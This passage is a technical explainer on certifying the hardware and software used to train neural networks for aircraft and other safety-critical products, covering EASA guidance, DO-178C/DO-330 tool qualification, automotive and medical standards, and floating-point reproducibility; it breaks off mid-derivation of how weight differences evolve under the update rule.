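# Assuring the software and hardware used to train safety-critical neural networks

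## What the training stack is and why certifiers ask about it

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. Two networks with the same structure but different weights can do quite different jobs. A computer, rather than a programmer, sets the weights through training, which means adjusting them repeatedly until the network's outputs on a large set of examples are close to the correct ones. The training stack is the hardware and software that do this work, from the graphics processor (GPU) at the bottom to a framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow at the top, where developers define the network.

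Companies now want to put neural networks into aircraft, cars and medical devices, where a wrong answer can kill people. The authorities that approve such products ask for evidence of how each part was developed. Between July 2020 and May 2021, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds flight control software, worked on what that evidence could look like for a neural network, using a system that spots other aircraft in camera images as their example. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) presents the results. Its main text dates from 2021, and the 2024 edition adds an appendix on GPUs.

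### How training works

Training repeats a short cycle. In the forward pass, the computer feeds an example, such as a photograph of the sky, through the network to get an answer. A loss function turns the gap between that answer and the right one into a single number, the loss. In the backward pass, the computer works out how much the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. The update then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

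The backward pass is the chain rule from calculus. Cima and colleagues draw a small network in which two functions f and g, with weights w₁ and w₂, feed a third function h, with weight w₃, whose output goes to the loss L. The effect of w₁ on the loss is then

∂L/∂w₁ = ∂L/∂h × ∂h/∂f × ∂f/∂w₁

and the simplest update rule is w₁ ← w₁ − η ∂L/∂w₁, where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. The computer starts at the loss and multiplies its way back towards the input, hence the name. A network that finds objects in camera images can have on the order of 100 million weights, and training might take millions of steps. Each step starts from the weights that the previous step left, so a wrong number anywhere in the calculation feeds into everything after it. Later steps may wash the error out, or they may not.

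Almost none of this machinery goes into the finished product. Developers export the network's structure and weights, and strip out the gradient calculations, logs and training state. In the systems that EASA and Daedalean considered, the weights then stay fixed while the product is in service.

A network is trained on one set of machines and runs on another. The training environment must process large amounts of data and run both the forward and backward passes. It typically consists of commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) parts, such as GPU clusters and TensorFlow, that were not built for aircraft. The inference environment is the onboard computer. It runs only the forward pass, on a small stream of live data, in real time, and the standards for airborne equipment apply to it in full. One set of machines could in principle serve both purposes, but Cima and colleagues think this unlikely because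 the requirements differ so much. They also argue that certifiers cannot ignore the training environment, even though it stays on the ground, because it produces the model that flies.

### One convolution, from PyTorch to the chip

The layers of the stack are easiest to see by following a single instruction down through them:

`nn.Conv2d(in_channels=1, out_channels=6, kernel_size=3)`

This line comes from a PyTorch program that Cima and colleagues print. The program defines a variant of LeNet, a classic network for reading handwritten digits, and the line specifies a convolution. The computer slides a 3-by-3 grid of weights across a greyscale image, and at each position it multiplies the nine weights by the nine pixels beneath them and adds up the products. Six grids, or filters, make 54 weights, plus six constants that PyTorch adds by default. On a 32-by-32-pixel image each filter fits in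 900 positions, so the layer needs 48,600 multiplications per image. A plain program for this needs four nested loops and about a dozen lines, but the code that actually runs is much more complicated.

PyTorch, a framework that began at Facebook, turns the line of code into one node of a computational graph, records what the backward pass will need, and looks for code that can do the arithmetic on the available machine. Google's TensorFlow does the same job. Both frameworks are open source, so anyone with enough time can read their code. In 2021, PyTorch used a modified BSD licence and TensorFlow used Apache 2.0.

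**The kernel library.** On an NVIDIA GPU, the framework normally passes a convolution to cuDNN, NVIDIA's collection of tuned kernels. A kernel here is a small program that runs in parallel on the GPU. The four nested loops do one multiplication at a time, which would leave most of a GPU idle, so cuDNN holds several implementations of the same operation. According to NVIDIA, the library chooses among them using heuristics that depend on the size of the problem, and it generates some kernels only when the program runs. The developer may therefore not know which program computed the 48,600 products. Cima and colleagues point out that even on perfect hardware, it might not be straightforward to guarantee that the implementation matches the graph.

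The core of cuDNN is closed source. The Python package comes under a licence that NVIDIA labels proprietary, and NVIDIA ships version 9.25 as binaries of roughly 400 to 600 megabytes. *cuDNN Frontend (FE)*, the NVIDIA layer through which most programmers reach the library, has the permissive MIT licence. It now includes source code for a growing number of kernels, including attention and matrix multiplication but not convolution. PyTorch also has a compiler that bypasses cuDNN for some simpler steps, such as the activation function that follows the convolution, by writing its own kernels.

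**CUDA or ROCm.** The next layer down puts the image and the weights into GPU memory and launches the chosen kernel. NVIDIA's version is CUDA. A CUDA kernel may be supplied in PTX, an instruction set for an idealised machine. NVIDIA documents PTX, but the code that translates it into the real chip's instructions is proprietary. NVIDIA's *EULA* (2025), the licence for version 13.0 of the CUDA toolkit and for the driver, forbids customers from reverse engineering any of this software.

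AMD's version, ROCm, is mostly open source. AMD's *ROCm licenses* lists the programming interface and MIOpen, AMD's counterpart to cuDNN, under the MIT licence, and the part of the driver that runs inside the operating system under the GPL, another open-source licence. AMD's *ROCm license* (2026) names two packages that come only as binaries, a decoder for profiling traces and a set of CPU optimisations, neither of which computes convolutions on the GPU.

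**The driver.** The operating system controls the GPU, its memory and its queue of jobs through the driver. Part of the driver runs inside the operating-system kernel, the privileged core of a system such as Linux, and another part runs outside it, in user space. Cima and colleagues listed NVIDIA's driver as proprietary in 2021, but in May 2022 NVIDIA published source code for the kernel part. Armstrong (2024), in *NVIDIA Transitions Fully Towards Open-Source GPU Kernel Modules*, announced that the company would move to the open version entirely, and NVIDIA now supports its Blackwell chips and their successors with that version only. NVIDIA did not open the user-space part. OSNews reported in 2022 that it would stay closed, and customers get identical user-space components whichever version of the kernel part they install.

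Small processors inside the GPU run their own software, called firmware. AMD's firmware is no more open than its rival's. The Linux distribution Debian supplies it as binary files in the package *firmware-amd-graphics*, which Debian classifies as "non-free". The firmware is a plausible reason why Cima and colleagues called AMD's driver "pseudo-open source".

The multiplications happen only on the **chip**. A GPU often has thousands of processing units, which share caches and memory under complex scheduling, and vendors treat much of how the GPU divides work among them as a trade secret.

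The backward pass follows the same path but uses different kernels, which compute the gradients for those 54 weights. The aircraft's software never runs these kernels, so a mistake in one of them leaves no trace there except in the values of the weights.

### What certifiers normally rely on

Aviation authorities demand more rigour for some components than for others. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from companies such as Airbus, Thales and Renault, describes the procedure for large aeroplanes. Engineers list the aircraft's functions and rate how bad it would be to lose each one, from "no safety effect" to "catastrophic". The severity, together with any protection in the design such as a redundant second system, determines the function's Design Assurance Level (DAL), from E for the mildest failures to A for the worst.

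For software, the level determines which objectives a developer has to meet in DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) counts 43 objectives for verification alone and analyses the much smaller set that applies to low-criticality software. Confidence in the software comes from a trail that a person can follow. Engineers write high-level requirements and refine them into low-level ones, which a programmer turns into source code that a colleague can read. Trace data link every requirement, in both directions, to the code that implements it and the tests that exercise it. Coverage measures show which code the tests never reached, which may point to a missing test or to a function that isn't in the requirements.

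These checks do not work for learned weights. No one can trace a particular weight to the requirement it serves, and no reviewer can read a table of 100 million numbers and judge whether it is right. A developer can achieve full coverage, but this shows almost nothing about the network's behaviour. The code of a network is a few simple loops over large arrays, and Dmitriev and colleagues cite a case in which one random test input reached all of it. They do find a way to satisfy the standard at Level D, the second lowest, by treating the trained network as a set of low-level requirements, because the objectives for low-level requirements do not apply at that level. Those objectives do apply from Level C upwards, so the method cannot be used there.

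Delseny and colleagues say that learned components are difficult to certify because data, rather than written instructions, determine their behavior, and the existing standards do not consider activities such as collecting data or training a model. EASA's response is learning assurance, a set of planned actions meant to give confidence that developers found and corrected the errors in a learning process.

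In a conventional project, the reviewed source code is an independent description of what the program should do. If a compiler mistranslates it, reviewers and testers can compare the result with the source. Weights have no equivalent description, because although the training program and data define what the weights should be, the only practical way to find their values is to run the training stack. Cima and colleagues therefore compare the stack to a compiler, a tool whose output ends up in the aircraft. The standards have rules about when such tools need evidence of their own.

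### The concern

The "major concern" of Cima and colleagues is that it might be difficult to obtain guarantees about what the training stack computes. They give three reasons: the manufacturers' software is closed, the stack is very complex, and training uses other people's computers.

They mention the manufacturers' proprietary drivers and lack of support, transparency and guarantees. NVIDIA has since opened part of its driver, but its terms still support these concerns. It supplies the CUDA toolkit and the driver "as is", caps its liability at ten US dollars, and describes the software as "not tested or certified" for the design or operation of systems whose failure could threaten life, such as avionics. Because the clause covers design, it seems to apply even to a company that uses CUDA only on the ground, to train a network for an aircraft.

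They measure complexity by counting source files. In April 2021, TensorFlow contained more than 9,500 C++ files and 3,000 Python files. A reviewer who read ten files every working day would need about five years, and the code would change in the meantime. The count is a crude measure because a given network will use only some of the files, but it also leaves out everything below the framework.

Developers often train on rented cloud machines, and some hardware, such as Google's TPU chips, may be available only that way. The customer sends a program and data and gets weights back. Cima and colleagues ask how one can ensure that a third party's machines execute the expected instructions.

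A developer can avoid some of these problems by choosing different suppliers, but the stack will still be large. A company that trains on AMD hardware can read the source code of nearly everything above the firmware, though it still has to deal with a framework of thousands of files. A company that buys its own NVIDIA machines no longer relies on a cloud provider's assurances, but it still runs NVIDIA's binaries.

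Cima and colleagues also concede that the training environment does not have to work in real time and does not need very high reliability "as long as errors are detected". If a GPU fails halfway through a run and the program crashes, the developers lose some time and start again, but no flight is affected. Ordinary commercial machines are good enough when failures are detected in this way.

A certifier can accept a training stack that fails often, provided it fails visibly. A stack that may fail silently is much harder to accept. For example, one kernel might compute a slightly wrong gradient for one size of image. This would cause no crash or warning, and the resulting weights would look like any others. The certifier therefore needs to know what must be true of the stack, from the framework down to the chip, before anyone can trust the model it produces.

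## When a training tool has to be qualified

Standards for safety-critical software already have rules on how far a developer may trust a tool. Tool qualification means gathering evidence that a tool works well enough for the developer to rely on its output without checking it. TASKING's *DO-330 Software tool qualification considerations* (2026) describes the aim as a tool that is dependable enough for its intended use, in proportion to the risks its errors might create.

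Qualification is different from certification. An aviation authority certifies a product, such as an aircraft or an engine, and approves the software as part of it, but does not certify compilers. The applicant qualifies a tool for a stated use, in a stated version, on a particular project, and submits the evidence with the rest of the project's paperwork. A vendor can sell a kit of ready-made evidence, but each customer must still show that it fits their use of the tool. Whether PyTorch is good enough to qualify therefore depends on what it will be used for.

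### The aviation rule

DO-178C defines when a tool must be qualified, and its companion document, DO-330 (published in Europe as ED-215), lists the objectives the tool must then meet. LDRA, a maker of software testing tools, points out that DO-330 is a stand-alone document that the car and space industries may also use.

A developer must qualify a tool if it eliminates, reduces or automates a process that DO-178C requires, and nobody verifies its output as section 6 of the standard specifies. For example, engineers can use a code generator without qualifying it if they review and test its output exactly as they would handwritten code.

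Cima and colleagues compare the training stack to a compiler, which normally does not need to be qualified under this rule. A compiler automates the translation of source code into machine code, but the team then tests the machine code against the requirements. Under DO-178C, a compiler is acceptable for a product once that product has passed verification. At Level A, the team must also account for any machine code it cannot trace back to the source.

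If the rule applies, the developer works out which of three criteria the tool meets. The previous edition, DO-178B, had only two categories, for development tools and verification tools. AFuzion's *DO-330 Introduction* attributes the change to hybrid tools, which verify something and also let developers skip later work.

- Criterion 1 covers a tool whose output becomes part of the airborne software, so that the tool could insert an error. A code generator is the usual example.
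- Criterion 2 covers a tool that automates a verification step, and so could miss an error, when the developer also uses its results to justify dropping some other step. For example, a team might use a program that searches source code for possible overflows, and then leave out the overflow checks that it would otherwise have written into the code.
- Criterion 3 covers a tool that could miss an error but replaces only the step that it automates, such as a program that measures test coverage.

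The criterion and the software's DAL together determine the Tool Qualification Level (TQL), which ranges from 1 (the strictest) to 5. There is no TQL for Level E software because DO-178C sets no objectives for it.

| Software level | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

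The levels differ mainly in how much evidence they require about the tool's internals. For TQL-5, the developer writes down what the tool must do on this project and tests that it does so, without needing to know how it was built. From TQL-4 up to TQL-1, the strictest level, the evidence also includes the tool's own detailed requirements and tests against them. TQL-3 adds the tool's design and source code, with tests that execute every statement. The requirements for TQL-1 are close to those of DO-178C for Level A flight software.

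Only the lower half of the table currently matters for neural networks. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that EASA will initially not accept applications with learned components at Level A or B. A training tool that falls under Criterion 1 would therefore need TQL-3 or TQL-4.

The table applies to software tools. European guidance on COTS electronics, AMC 20-152A, covers chips installed in aircraft, not GPUs in a data centre.

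### Cars, factories and medical devices

Under Part 8 of ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, a developer rates each tool on two scales, tool impact (TI) and tool error detection (TD). Tool impact is TI1 if the developer can argue that no malfunction of the tool could introduce an error into a safety-related part or fail to detect one, and TI2 otherwise. Tool error detection measures the developer's confidence that the development process would prevent or catch a malfunction and the bad output it causes. High confidence gives TD1, medium gives TD2, and everything else is TD3.

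The two ratings determine the tool confidence level (TCL). A TI1 tool gets TCL1 whatever its error detection rating. A TI2 tool gets TCL1, TCL2 or TCL3 according to whether its error detection is TD1, TD2 or TD3. Despite the name, a higher TCL means that the tool needs more evidence, and a TCL1 tool needs no qualification.

For TCL2 and TCL3, ISO 26262 offers four methods:

- building an argument from past use of the tool
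- evaluating the process by which its makers developed it
- validating the tool by testing it against its requirements
- developing the tool to a safety standard in the first place

The preferred qualification methods depend on the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A to D. D is the strictest, the reverse of the order in aviation. For a TCL3 tool, past use and process evaluation are "highly recommended" at ASIL A and B, while validation and development to a safety standard are "highly recommended" at C and D.

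To use a tool's past use as evidence, the developer needs systematic records of malfunctions from comparable uses, and the argument holds only for the version those records cover. PyTorch has millions of users, but their public bug reports don't meet these conditions, because they come from people doing very different things on different machines and leave out silent errors that nobody noticed.

IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial safety systems, sorts offline tools into three classes by how they could affect the finished program. A T1 tool, such as a text editor, contributes nothing to the executable code or its data. A T2 tool tests or verifies, so a fault in it could hide a defect but not create one. A T3 tool produces output that contributes directly or indirectly to the executable code, including data, so a framework that produces weights would seem to be T3. The developer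 needs evidence from past use, validation or both that a T3 tool conforms to its specification or documentation. Without such evidence, the developer may instead control the failures that a faulty tool could cause, for instance by building the same function twice with different tools.

Medical device makers more often encounter the term SOUP, or software of unknown provenance. IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, defines this as ready-made software that wasn't developed for use in a medical device, or older software without adequate development records. For all but the lowest-risk software, the manufacturer must state what the SOUP needs to do, specify the hardware and software it runs on, and check the supplier's list of known bugs. The definition covers software that goes into the device, so PyTorch is SOUP if a hospital scanner uses it to run its network. If the manufacturer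 used PyTorch only for training, it is a production tool, and ISO 13485, the quality management standard for medical devices, requires the manufacturer to validate it for that purpose, with effort proportionate to the risk.

### A runway-sign detector

Suppose a team trains a network in PyTorch to recognise the red signs that mark the entrance to a runway. A camera on the aircraft sends images to the network, and the system warns the pilots if they are about to taxi past a sign without clearance. The team's safety assessment puts the system at Level C.

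PyTorch can insert an error into the airborne software, because it produces the model's weights and a faulty gradient calculation can change them. It also automates a development process, since engineers on a conventional project would write the detection rules themselves. DO-178C requires a tool to be qualified if it automates a process and its output is not verified. PyTorch meets the first condition, and if it also meets the second, it falls under Criterion 1 and needs TQL-3. Whether the weights count as verified depends on how strong the evidence from testing the model is.

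There is a good argument that testing is enough. The team cares about what the detector does, and no requirement specifies particular weights. The team can hold several thousand photographs out of training, run the finished detector on them, and count the missed signs. It would have to do this even with a perfect framework, because too few signs in snow in the training data, or unlucky random starting weights, can also produce a bad network. A test that can catch bad weights from those causes should also catch many of those produced by a faulty tool.

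The argument against leaving a training tool unqualified starts from Section 6 of DO-178C, which requires reviews, traces and coverage analysis as well as tests. A compiler can go unqualified partly because reviewers have already read the source code, so the tests are only one of several checks. Reviews, traces and coverage analysis do not work for learned weights, so assurance depends almost entirely on testing, which covers only a sample of the inputs the detector will meet.

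This invented example shows how a tool error might get through testing. Suppose the requirement allows the detector to miss 2% of signs, and that it would miss 100 out of 10,000 test images, or 1%, if the training software and hardware worked correctly. A fault in one kernel ruins what the network learns about frosted signs, which appear in 30 of the test images. Even if the detector misses all 30, it misses at most 130 images in total, or 1.3%, and still passes. A team that had set a separate requirement for frosted signs, and collected enough pictures of them, would have found the problem.

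Where the team runs the test also matters. A fault in a forward-pass kernel distorts the network's outputs during training, and training may adjust the weights to compensate. If the team then tests the model on the same machines with the same kernel, the results will look fine. But the aircraft's computer does the arithmetic correctly, so the adjusted weights will produce errors there. The team can catch these errors by testing on the aircraft's computer, or by comparing outputs from the two environments image by image.

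Under the automotive scheme, the need to qualify PyTorch also depends on how well the team's tests would catch its errors. If the team sold the detector for use on airport buses and treated the bus as a road vehicle, PyTorch would be rated TI2 because its malfunctions can introduce errors. If the team could argue with high confidence that its tests and comparisons would catch the resulting bad weights, the rating would be TD1 and PyTorch would need no qualification. If it had little basis for confidence, PyTorch would be rated TD3 and TCL3, at the opposite end of the scale.

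ISO 26262 has a middle rating for tests that are decent but incomplete. DO-178C has none, so an applicant and an authority who agree on every fact of the project could still disagree about whether PyTorch needs qualification at TQL-3 or no qualification at all. The literal text of DO-178C seems to favour TQL-3, because it refers to verification as specified in section 6 and not to testing alone. Regulators' newer texts on AI tend to favour no qualification.

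### Extending the criteria to data and training

Although a developer may be able to avoid qualifying a tool by testing well, *Tool Qualification Aspects in ML-Based Airborne Systems Development* (Dmitriev, Kaakai and colleagues, 2023) proposes qualifying tools to make up for some of the known gaps in traceability and coverage. If engineers cannot inspect the weights, they can at least have evidence about the tools that produced them.

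The paper compares DO-330 with DO-200B, the standard for processing aeronautical data such as navigation databases, and examines how both classify tools in machine learning workflows. It proposes extending the qualification criteria to tools that manage data or train models.

The existing criteria fit data tools badly. For example, a program might crop photographs of runway signs and attach a label to each. Its output is not part of the airborne software, so Criterion 1 does not obviously apply. It does no verification, so Criteria 2 and 3 do not apply either. But if it shifts every label by one row, the network learns the wrong signs, and if the team prepares its test images with the same program, the test labels will contain the same error and the tests will not reveal it. Because testing the model offers little protection against such errors, the case for qualifying data tools is in one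 respect stronger than the case for qualifying PyTorch.

The proposal by Dmitriev and colleagues would make it somewhat clearer which criterion applies to training tools, but the evidence would still be difficult to gather. Qualification would also leave some gaps, since even a perfectly qualified framework produces weights that nobody can trace to a requirement.

### What the AI-specific texts require

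EASA's most detailed published position is a concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (Issue 2, March 2024). It is non-binding guidance for early applicants and covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them. Objective LM-02 requires the applicant to identify the hardware and software of the training environment, and Objective LM-03 to "document the credit sought from the training environment and qualify the environment accordingly".

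In certification, an applicant takes "credit" for a tool by relying on trust in it as part of the case for the product, usually in place of other evidence. An applicant who seeks no credit for the training environment therefore has to identify it but, on the natural reading, does not have to qualify it.

An applicant can take credit for the training environment without noticing. Another objective, LM-04, requires numerical bounds on how much worse the network might perform on new data than it did in development. Some of these bounds depend on properties of the learning algorithm, and are meaningless if the training stack ran a subtly different algorithm. An applicant who uses one is therefore relying on the training environment. EASA also mentions bounds that come from testing on a large separate data set. These apply to the trained weights regardless of how the stack produced them, but they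 require much more data.

The concept paper sets out means of compliance for LM-02 and LM-04 but not for LM-03. These are methods EASA expects to accept for meeting an objective. Without them, an applicant who wants credit for GPUs and PyTorch has no indication of what evidence would satisfy the agency.

Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, say the preferred approach is to rely as little as possible on the training environment and concentrate on the fixed model that goes into service. They say an applicant would have to qualify the training environment if, for example, it wanted to claim that the training process reliably produces a safe model. Their paper also describes a small network by Collins that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, for which the company and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American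 regulator, agreed on a method of compliance. That system is only Level D, and Collins's submission described the training procedure, including the tools and parameter choices.

Other objectives in the concept paper apply to parts of the stack without mentioning qualification. Applicants should trace each data set to its source and show that every operation on the data is reproducible, which partly addresses the problem of the labelling program. They should also give evidence that training itself is reproducible. The suggested methods estimate statistically how much the results vary, so the aim seems to be similar performance across runs rather than identical weights. A kernel that makes the same mistake every time could therefore meet this objective. Applicants also have to validate any conversion of the model after training and identify the tools used.

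EASA has since restated the general principle in *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities. EASA (2026) wrote that tools whose outputs are "fully and independently verified may not require qualification", while a tool that people rely on without such checks should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. The passage concerns tools that themselves contain AI, but the condition is almost the same as the one in DO-178C. Full verification is hard to achieve for a neural network. The runway-sign team's 10,000 photographs, for example, are independent of the training run but do not fully verify the weights.

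Binding rules are still some way off. EASA is preparing them under rulemaking task RMT.0742, and in November 2025 it published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, for three months of comment. EASA describes the proposal as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the European Union's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a second proposal will apply the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. In September 2026 EASA was still moving towards requirements for each area (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). EASA (2026) also put a proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper out for comment until August, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more autonomous systems.

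ISO/PAS 8800:2024, a specification on AI safety in road vehicles, treats confidence in AI development frameworks as a separate subject, alongside the general tool rules in ISO 26262. ISO is also drafting ISO/IEC 22440, on functional safety and AI systems across industries. ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views of AI-based tooling* (2026), a set of slides from a workshop on using Linux in safety-critical systems, lists "AI Tool Classification and Qualification" as an appendix to the draft. The phrase could cover tools that contain AI, such as coding assistants, as well as tools used to build AI, such as PyTorch, and a rule written for coding assistants might not help much with PyTorch.

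Aviation's own industry standard for machine learning is also unfinished. A joint committee of two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, has worked on it since 2019 and will publish it as ED-324 and ARP6983. At an FAA meeting in August 2025, the committee expected to publish in June 2026. By the ELISA workshop that month, the date had moved to the end of the year. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December.

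According to SAE International and EUROCAE's slides from the FAA meeting, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue will cover only supervised learning, where the training examples come with correct answers, and only models that do not change in service. Developers may use it only up to Level C. These limits are meant to guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments, which may partly explain the delay.

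None of the points on those slides is about training tools. SAE International and EUROCAE present the new standard as filling a gap without changing the existing ones, so DO-330 will probably continue to govern tools, with its three criteria unchanged. If so, the disagreement over whether testing verifies the weights will carry over into the new standard unless the final text addresses it.

### Qualifying a whole framework

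No company appears to have announced that it has qualified all of PyTorch or TensorFlow for training, but companies have qualified other kinds of demanding tools. The code generator in Ansys's SCADE product, which turns engineering diagrams into C code, is available with evidence for TQL-1. In 2023 the German company Ferrous Systems obtained qualification under ISO 26262, up to ASIL D, for Ferrocene, its version of the open-source Rust compiler. Open-source origins and a large code base therefore don't necessarily rule out qualification.

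Both of those tools translate a language with defined rules, so a tester can write a small input, work out the correct output and compare it with the tool's. A training framework is harder to test because its output depends on the whole data set, the random starting weights and millions of steps. No tester can work out by hand what the 54 filter weights of a LeNet layer should be after training. Testers can check individual operations, such as one convolution and its gradient, and then argue that correct operations produce a correct training run.

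For the runway-sign detector at TQL-3, the team would write requirements for every PyTorch function it uses, link them to the design and the code, review that code, and run tests that execute every statement. The team could reduce this work considerably by using few functions. A simple image network needs convolution, an activation function, pooling, a loss and an update rule, plus the gradients. The team would still have to show that the rest of PyTorch cannot interfere with these functions, freeze the version, and analyse the effect of every later upgrade.

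cuDNN, which does the arithmetic, would then be an obstacle, because the team does not have its source code and so cannot review it or measure its coverage. DO-330 allows for COTS tools by dividing the objectives between the tool's maker and its user, but this requires the maker's cooperation, and NVIDIA's licence terms suggest that it would not cooperate. The team could try to treat cuDNN as part of the environment in which PyTorch runs, like the operating system under a compiler, and test only the connection between the two. An authority might reasonably object that this leaves out the part most likely to insert an error.

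Under the DO-330 table, the team could do less qualification work if it left PyTorch unqualified and wrote a small, separate program to check its output, for instance by recalculating training steps and comparing the results. The checker puts nothing into the aircraft and can only miss errors, so it falls under Criterion 3 and needs TQL-5 instead of TQL-3. The team would not have to examine the internals of PyTorch or cuDNN, but it would have to persuade the authority that the checks cover enough of the run. It would also need a definition of a correct step precise enough to program.

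## What it means for the stack to compute the right result

A program that rechecks PyTorch's training steps needs a correct answer to compare them with, and the obvious source is the mathematics. A network's computational graph defines a function over the real numbers, and Cima and colleagues note that this function is unambiguous. The chain rule defines its gradient, and the update rule defines the next set of weights. Once a team has fixed the training data, their order and the random starting weights, these definitions determine one correct result for the whole run, except at a few points where the gradient does not exist.

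No computer produces that result, because computers store each number in a fixed number of bits (usually 32 or fewer on a GPU) and round as they go. A program running on one stack therefore computes a slightly different function from the one in the graph, and another stack may compute yet another. For this reason, Cima and colleagues treat a trained model as tied to the environment that produced it. They think it is reasonable to expect the aircraft's computer to match the mathematical function to within controlled rounding errors, but say this might be much harder to show for the training stack.

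### Rounding and the order of addition

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Near 100,000,000, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 8 apart, so a computer that adds 1 to 100,000,000 rounds the result back to 100,000,000. This gives

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

Every step here is correct under IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic, which requires the exact result of each operation, rounded to the nearest number the format can represent. The two answers differ only because the computer did the steps in a different order. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) demonstrates this with a program that shuffled eight numbers 10,000 times and added them up each time. The true total is zero, but the program got 102 different answers.

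Training involves many long sums. In the LeNet layer with 54 weights, each weight is used at 900 positions on every image, and its gradient adds up one product per position. With a batch of 64 images, that is 57,600 products per weight. The gradient formula does not specify the order in which to add them. Adding them one at a time would be slow, so a kernel typically splits them among many cores, each core adds up its share, and the kernel then combines the partial sums. The best way to split them depends on the chip, so the order often differs between GPUs.

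The order can also change between two runs on the same machine. Some kernels use atomic additions, in which each core adds its share to a common total as soon as it is ready. The hardware includes every contribution but does not control which core finishes first. *RepDL* (Xie, Zhang and Chen, 2025) points out that the order can also change because libraries such as cuDNN can time several implementations of an operation and keep the fastest. If two are about equally fast, a small delay on a busy machine can decide which one the library uses for the run.

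Other differences arise when the software changes. A compiler may turn (a + b) × c into a × c + b × c, or merge a multiplication and an addition into one instruction that rounds once instead of twice. Even the framework's documentation leaves room for choice. PyTorch defines batch normalisation, a common step that rescales a layer's values, as

(x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) × w + b

A library can divide first, as written, or compute w / √(σ² + ε) once and multiply by that. Both methods give the same result over the real numbers, but in 32-bit arithmetic their results can differ in the last digits.

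These effects are probably more common in the backward pass than in the forward pass. Thinking Machines Lab says the forward pass of a typical language model contains no atomic additions. NVIDIA's *Deterministic Training and Reproducibility* lists cuDNN's convolution algorithms and the backward pass of attention, a building block of language models, among the kernels that are nondeterministic by default. It says gradients can differ slightly between runs as a result.

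### Five standards of equality

If exact agreement with the mathematics is impossible, a specification has to state how close is close enough. Cima and colleagues list several conditions for deciding whether a model keeps its properties when engineers convert it or move it to another machine. The same conditions apply when comparing a training stack with a reference. In the table, f is the reference, g is the version under test, m measures the distance between two outputs, and ε and ε′ are small positive numbers. Their conditions are in the middle three rows, with a stricter standard above and a looser one below.

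| Standard | Condition |
|---|---|
| Bitwise equality | g(x) and f(x) have the same bits for every input x |
| Equal on every input | g(x) = f(x) for every x |
| Within a tolerance on every input | m(f(x), g(x)) < ε for every x |
| Close on average | P(g(x) = f(x)) > 1 − ε′, or E[m(f(x), g(x))] < ε |
| Equal test performance | f and g have the same average error on a test set |

P is the probability, and E the average, over the inputs the system will meet in operation.

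Bitwise equality is only slightly stricter than equality of values. For example, zero and negative zero are equal but have different bits. Whether f is the real-number function or another program matters more in practice. Almost no network can equal its real-number function on every input, since a result as simple as 1/3 has no exact binary form. A team that wants identical bits therefore has to name a reference program and fix the order of every sum in it. *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* (2026) writes such an order as a list of the two entries to add at each step. Even the nine products at one position of a 3-by-3 filter can be bracketed in 1,430 ways without rearranging them.

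The looser standards allow dangerous errors. In the runway-sign example, a fault that ruined detection of only the frosted signs affected 30 of 10,000 test images. The faulty detector could agree with a correct one on 99.7% of inputs, which satisfies "close on average" for any ε′ above 0.3%. Equal test performance is an even weaker standard, because two detectors that each miss 100 signs may miss entirely different ones.

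#### One operation, one step, one run

For a single addition, multiplication or square root, IEEE 754 determines the result down to the last bit. It does not do so for sums of many numbers. *Generalized Methodology for Determining Numerical Features of Hardware Floating-Point Matrix Multipliers* (2025) points out that the standard leaves these to the implementer. Here a tolerance is the natural choice. In 32-bit arithmetic, each rounding changes a result by at most a fraction u = 2⁻²⁴, so for n products p₁ to pₙ that a computer adds one after another,

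|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ n × u × (|p₁| + … + |pₙ|)

to a good approximation. For the 57,600 products in the weight gradient, n × u is about 0.34%. If the computer instead adds the products in pairs, then adds pairs of pairs, and so on, each product passes through only about 17 roundings, and the figure drops to 0.0001%. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis for Mixed-Precision Arithmetic* (2024) derives error bounds for tensor cores, the units in NVIDIA's GPUs that multiply matrices. Its analysis assumes that the multiplications add no error and that the additions run from left to right.

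A team could bound the error of a whole training step by chaining these bounds from one layer to the next. But each layer can magnify the error it receives, so the final bound may be too loose to be useful for a deep network. The two programs can still produce identical bits if they do the same operations in the same order.

For a full training run, bitwise equality may be easier to achieve than agreement within a tolerance. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a language model whose developers made every operation bitwise reproducible, from the starting weights to the final ones. A useful tolerance on the weights would need a proof that small differences stay small over the whole run, and in large networks they often grow. Without bitwise equality, a team can mostly just compare the behavior of the finished models statistically.

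The reason lies in the update rule. Suppose two runs reach the same step with weights w and w + d, where d is tiny. Each run then applies the update rule with step size η. If there were only one weight, the new difference would be roughly

(1 − ηh) × d

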